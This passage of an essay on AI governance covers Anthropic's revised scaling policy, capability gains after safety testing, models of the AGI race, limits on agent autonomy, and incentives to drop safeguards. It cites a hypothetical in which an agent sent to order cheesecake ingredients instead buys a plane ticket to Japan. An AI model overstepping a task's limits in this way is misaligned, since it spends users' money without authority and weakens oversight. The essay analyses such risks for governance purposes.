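- The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had come to favor competitiveness over safety.
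- One company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, add another reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then face expensive safeguards or even a pause.

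The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections, but it has moved some stronger ones, such as security against theft by governments, to the recommendations. It also promises to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and to report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances.

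Anthropic also raised one of the thresholds. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. A model now reaches the threshold when it can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic no longer commits to making such a case at that point, though it recommends that the industry do something similar.

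Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders see the revision as a broken promise, and that some now consider any such commitment by an AI company worthless. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the companies had created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years. He thinks it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

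Williams and Freund think the old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. But they worry that other developers will weaken their own commitments without matching Anthropic's new reports, and they note that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. The revised policy keeps a promise to delay, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted by Axios.

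The if-then rule worked when Anthropic could adopt the safeguard alone, but it failed when the company expected the safeguard to make it fall behind its rivals. This suggests that a threshold is more dependable when a law or an agreement binds rivals too. It also helps if someone other than the developer decides whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July, so the text remains easy for the company to change.

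### Gains after the safety tests

Even a firm threshold can miss a capability that appears after the test. Developers usually test a model before release, but its users can make it more capable without changing the model itself. In Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, researchers from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI describe three main kinds of gain:

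- Inference gain comes from letting a model use more computing power on each task. With a new technique of this kind, a small open model performed about as well as larger reasoning models, including one of OpenAI's.
- Systems gain comes from the harness. Google's Big Sleep combined a model with tools such as a debugger and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw.
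- Asset gain comes from something the developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialized hardware. This is the hardest to estimate, because the testers have no access to it either.

Safety rules often depend on a model's test score. For example, a policy might require stronger safeguards when a model succeeds at half of the tasks in a test of dangerous skills. A model could score 35 percent at release. Six months later, a better harness could add ten points, and letting the model work longer could add another ten. The system would then score 55 percent, but nothing would trigger a new test because nobody has released a new model. To allow for these gains, the developer would have needed to strengthen safeguards at a score of 30 percent.

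Such a buffer costs money because some models that never become dangerous will get the stricter safeguards. It is also hard to decide how large the buffer should be. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers estimate what a person with given resources could get the model to do in a given time, which is more manageable than finding its absolute limit. They also recommend retesting models after release, watching public sites for new techniques, and forecasting how much more capable a model could become. Forecasts look most promising for inference gain, where researchers have found regular patterns.

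Their other proposals are for companies other than the model's developer. A company that builds a much more capable agent on someone else's model could run its own safety tests. Cloud providers could look for unusual patterns of computing, although privacy law, cost and the difficulty of telling misuse from ordinary work may make this impractical.

One objection is that the underlying model still sets the limit, since most of the impressive harnesses use models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept that the model remains important, but reply that cheap improvements outside it let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the most advanced systems don't improve. Their reply is persuasive for misuse. They are less certain about their alternatives, and concede that spreading the effort over many rules could produce a fragmented system. Most of them also work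 for a developer that would share some of its responsibilities under these proposals.

### Bringing scarcity back on purpose

If scarcity used to provide safety, governments could try to restore that scarcity by limiting computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows why that might backfire. It models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the company down.

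In the model, giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of companies. Below a critical number, companies still expect to gain from achieving AGI, and extra resources can make AGI safer because companies can spend more on safety as well as speed. Limiting their resources can then make AGI more dangerous. Above the critical number, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, and more resources increase the danger.

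Dziuda, of the University of Chicago, explains to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) why companies keep racing in this second situation. A catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. She suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A publicly funded project that put safety first could also help, partly by encouraging private companies to be more careful.

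The study, like the case of Ariane 5's overloaded computer, is a reason not to treat scarcity as safe in itself. Its model is theoretical, and a government can't use it to determine whether today's industry is above or below the critical number of companies. Reducing the number of companies also has drawbacks that are not the model's main focus, such as higher prices and concentrated power.

Gan's model makes a stronger case for a limit that binds everyone. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set their research spending to serve their joint interest, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 percent. These figures are illustrations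 rather than forecasts, since the 18 months and the 75 percent come from another group's scenario and Gan set the strength of competition to match the assumed speed of the race.

When one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so acting alone achieves much less than a common rule. A mild limit also adds little time. Halving the share of computing power that goes to research moves the end of the period only from 18 months to about 22, because total computing power keeps growing. Slowing down helps only if people learn something useful about safety in the meantime, and if they don't, the extra months can add exposure to risk.

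Faster safety research does not necessarily remove the need to limit capability. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies in a setting where the danger begins when capability runs ahead of safety. The companies can cooperate by pausing until safety catches up, but they can also end up racing, even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast AI is developed, so Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed. The audits could still make development safer at any given speed.

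Limits on autonomy are easier to try, because one company can apply them to its own agents. It could make every agent stop after an hour until a person restarts it, which would bring back the regular human contact that early agents had because their sessions were short. But people might restart the agent without looking, just as they approve prompts without reading them. Stopping before each irreversible step would interrupt less work and give the person a specific action to check. It generally seems better to restore the protection an old limit provided than the limit itself, which would also bring back the delays and failures that made engineers want to remove it.

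### Who gains when a safeguard goes

All five methods face the same obstacle. A team that removes a safeguard benefits at once, while the harm is rare, comes later and often falls on someone else.

A check that costs $30,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $2 million accident by three percentage points prevents an average of $60,000 of harm a year, so it is worth keeping. But a manager who removes it has a 97 percent chance of getting through the first year without that extra accident, and an 86 percent chance of getting through five. By then she may have been promoted or changed jobs, and the clean record will seem to show that the check was useless.

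Even a manager who plans for the long term can have reason to remove the check. If customers would bear 80 percent of the loss, the company's own share averages only $12,000 a year. Removing the check then gains the company $18,000 a year but costs everyone together $30,000. Gan finds the same problem among AI companies, because each gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only part of the danger it adds.

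Responsibility can also be hard to assign after something goes wrong. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is supposed to order ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Each party can blame the others, because the developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept control of the money, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent.

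Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organization to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated. Contracts and insurance could price that responsibility in advance, so a team's budget would show both what removing a safeguard saves and what it costs. This could work well for deleted databases and mistaken purchases. It would help much less with a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be no survivors to compensate.
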